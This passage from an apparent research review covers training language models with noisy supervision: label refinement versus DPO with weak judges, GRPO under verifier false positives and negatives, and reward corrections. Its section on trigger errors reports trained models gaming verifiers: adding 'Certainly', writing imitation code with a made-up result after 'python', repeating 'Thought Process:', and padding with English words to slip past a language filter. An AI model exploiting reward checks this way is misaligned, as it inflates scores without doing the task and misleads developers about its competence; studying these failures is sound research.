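The best β depended on how good the judge was. With perfect comparisons, smaller values worked better, because they let the model move further from its flawed starting point. With the weak judge, small values made the model worse, and only a narrow range of larger ones gave any improvement. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to overoptimisation, in which a model keeps improving by the judge's standard while getting worse at the task.

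The earlier formula for DPO's ideal model shows why the two needs conflict. Suppose the starting model has copied a mistake and writes the wrong answer 100 times as often as the right one. If the judge prefers the right answer in 90% of comparisons, β must be low enough to multiply that answer's odds by more than 100. But the judge can be just as consistent when it is mistaken. On a question where it prefers the wrong answer 90% of the time, the same β multiplies the wrong answer's odds by more than 100. Even if the right answer started out 50 times as likely as the wrong one, it would end up less likely.

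### Using the comparisons to fix the training answers

Iterative label refinement, or ILR, uses the same kind of comparisons to revise the demonstrations instead. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
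4. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the dataset and starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Fine-tune a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in demonstrations it has trained on. Restarting from the pretrained model allows a large change without many rounds of pushing the same probabilities apart.

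Ye and colleagues state that the dataset improves as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. That threshold is exact only if the new answers are right as often as the old ones. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it 60% of the time. If the new answer is right in 60 pairs, the judge accepts 36 improvements and 16 new errors. If it is right in only 40, the judge accepts 24 improvements and 24 new errors, so the dataset gets no better. ILR should therefore improve the dataset more slowly as the demonstrations approach the quality of what the models can write.

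The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K when Gemma 2B supervises Mistral-7B. Label smoothing and robust DPO correct for random flips in preference pairs.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| DPO, comparing new answers with demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
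| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Neither correction for random flips prevented the decline. The fourth row is a control in which DPO used the same kind of comparison as ILR. Accuracy still fell, so ILR's advantage does not come only from asking the judge easier questions. ILR also beat DPO in the other three settings. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without consulting the judge, performance dropped on every task, so even poor comparisons contained useful information.

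They repeated the experiment with online workers under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations for general instructions and up to a minute for each comparison. Asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, one worker described an unmapped forest, and another later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. ILR kept improving Llama 3 70B over two rounds. DPO improved the model slowly when β was large, and when β was small the model improved quickly and then levelled off.

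The human study is weaker evidence about poor judges than about poor demonstrations. Its results most resembled the simulation with poor demonstrations and accurate comparisons, which suggests that people could compare these answers well enough even when rushed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a rushed person may make different errors from someone who finds the task too difficult. They also tested only DPO, so RLHF with a separate reward model might behave differently.

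### How random verifier errors weaken the signal

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, so training treats it as a negative example and makes it less likely.

Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong answer 0. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards and b the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average rewards are

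right answer: 1 − b

wrong answer: a

and the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. If a share c of the group is right, the average reward is a + Jc. Subtracting this leaves

right answer: J(1 − c)

wrong answer: −Jc

With a perfect verifier, the push would be 1 − c on a right answer and −c on a wrong one. Random errors therefore shrink the average push on every answer by the same factor, J, and its direction stays the same as long as J is positive. The table shows this for a group in which half the answers are right.

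| | Perfect verifier | 10% false positives, 30% false negatives | 30% false positives, 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average reward, right answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average reward, wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Push on a right answer | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Push on a wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the factor slightly, from 0.6 to 0.61 in this example.

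Individual labels are much less trustworthy than these averages. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, a quarter of the answers marked wrong in this group are right. That share rises to three-quarters once the model answers correctly 90% of the time. Training can still work because the verifier rejects 90% of wrong answers and only 30% of right ones. Negative sample reinforcement, which trains only on rejected answers, relies on the same gap.

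Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the role of J and tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They flipped an accurate verifier's verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
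| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As the analysis predicts, the model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and got much worse when it was negative. Rad and colleagues argue that noise with a positive J only slows learning, so a model trained for long enough would reach the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. Their runs were too short to test this. Their analysis also predicts that final accuracy depends on J if training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which many developers use.

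### Whether training tolerates noisy rewards

Some experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of noise. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies, describes one in which Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when it was trained without noise.

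In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the score was within one point of the 89.0 reached without noise. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise, because it exactly reverses the update from each affected group, and the unreversed groups outweigh those updates. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the rewards of individual answers, a rate of just 10% lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4.

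Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined an experiment in which Shao, Li and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. The keys were answers that the same model had produced and a checking program had rejected. The trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 was still within 5% of the accuracy from training on correct keys.

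Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these "wrong" keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the program hadn't recognised the right answer in a different format. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem and removed each key that matched one, which came to 16.4% of the dataset. Their claim that at least 16% of the keys were correct is too firm, because they accept that GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, so some of the removed keys may really have been wrong.

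When the model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, its MATH-500 score was 9.0 points lower than with correct answer keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the requested box. Smaller amounts of noise did less harm. When 10% of the keys were wrong, the average score over five maths tests fell by 1.5 points.

Real annotation errors also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD by hand and corrected 372. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the originals than on the corrected versions.

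Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of these results are compatible because they concern different errors. A randomly reversed reward does not favour any particular wrong answer, whereas answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes reward the wrong answers it already tends to give. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong keys than from the correct ones. It is therefore odd that Gupta and Joshi class such keys among the errors that a model cannot exploit.

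Correct labels did contaminate the "noisy" dataset that Zhu and Kang checked. Such labels cannot explain another of Shao and colleagues' results, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, which use no answer key. But that result is poor evidence that training works despite noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that other model families gained little or got worse, and that the test may have been in the Qwen model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the gain as unsettled.

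The finding that models tolerate random errors also holds, but less generally than some of its supporters suggest. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

### When a model can learn to trigger the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with deliberate blind spots. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, a task simple enough that they could track every error. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier.

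Even extreme false negatives mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then learned the arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, the model cannot avoid the error and learns nothing about that subject.

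False positives had worse effects. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so training stalled because rewards within a group no longer differed. When the verifier accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but the outcome was worse, probably because this pushed the model to keep overestimating or underestimating.

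Other verifiers rewarded any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and otherwise reasoned much as before. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The J analysis cannot explain that collapse. This kind of verifier never rejects a right answer, so b is zero, J cannot fall below zero, and accuracy should at worst stay the same. But the analysis assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. Here, an answer containing "python" always earned a reward, while ordinary reasoning earned one only when it was right, which was about a fifth of the time at the start.

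### Which error does more damage

False positives do more damage than false negatives in most of the direct comparisons. At the same J, Rad and colleagues' model reached 14.6% with only false positives and 16.0% with only false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same order at lower noise rates. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO, averaged 48.4 on six tests without noise, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives.

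When errors are random, the difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives may depend on how hard the problems are. If the model is usually wrong, false positives add a lot of variation to the rewards, which shrinks the update because GRPO divides by their spread. For groups of eight and a starting accuracy of 13%, as in Rad and colleagues' experiment, the normalised gap between right and wrong answers is about a quarter larger with only false negatives than with only false positives. On problems that the model usually solves, the gap is larger with only false positives. Rad and colleagues cite their formula for late training, but it predicts faster progress without false negatives, and they found the opposite.

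Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. Swapping the rates therefore left the pattern of updates unchanged, so their method could not separate the effects. Gupta and Joshi cite them as advising developers to prioritise avoiding false positives, but Plesner and colleagues disclaim any such general preference.

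The gap is much larger when the model can learn to trigger the false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a language model judge tended to accept answers that began like a piece of reasoning. Eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

False positives do not always spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied real unit tests that let some faulty programs through. It reports that these false positives inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and that the errors did not spread over 800 steps.

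False negatives also harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking rejected answers with a small model called TinyV raised a final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Developers also have to consider which errors their verifier makes. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule-based checker has the higher J, 0.90 against 0.50, and makes only false negatives, the less dangerous kind of error.

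### Why corrections for random errors fail

If the error rates are known and the errors are random, a simple adjustment restores the average signal:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / J

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to −0.17. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so in practice the correction has to come after normalisation.

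Such corrections can help with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used reward models to mark answers to GSM8K problems. Its correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in four combinations of language model and reward model.

These corrections fail when the errors cluster on particular questions. Suppose half the answer keys are wrong. On those questions, the verifier rejects every right answer and rewards any wrong answer that matches the key. If 20% of the model's wrong answers match, J is −0.2 on those questions. The verifier makes no errors on the other half. If the model is equally accurate on both halves, the overall rates are 10% false positives and 50% false negatives, so the overall J is 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 makes every update 2.5 times as large, including the ones that teach wrong answers. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on data with 50% wrong keys and gave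 it the true error rates, but it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO.

When a model learns to trigger a verifier's errors, the error rates change during training. A developer who measured the "python" verifier on the model's early answers would have found few false positives and a J close to 1.

Egashira and colleagues had more success when they used an accurate verifier for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps meant that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.
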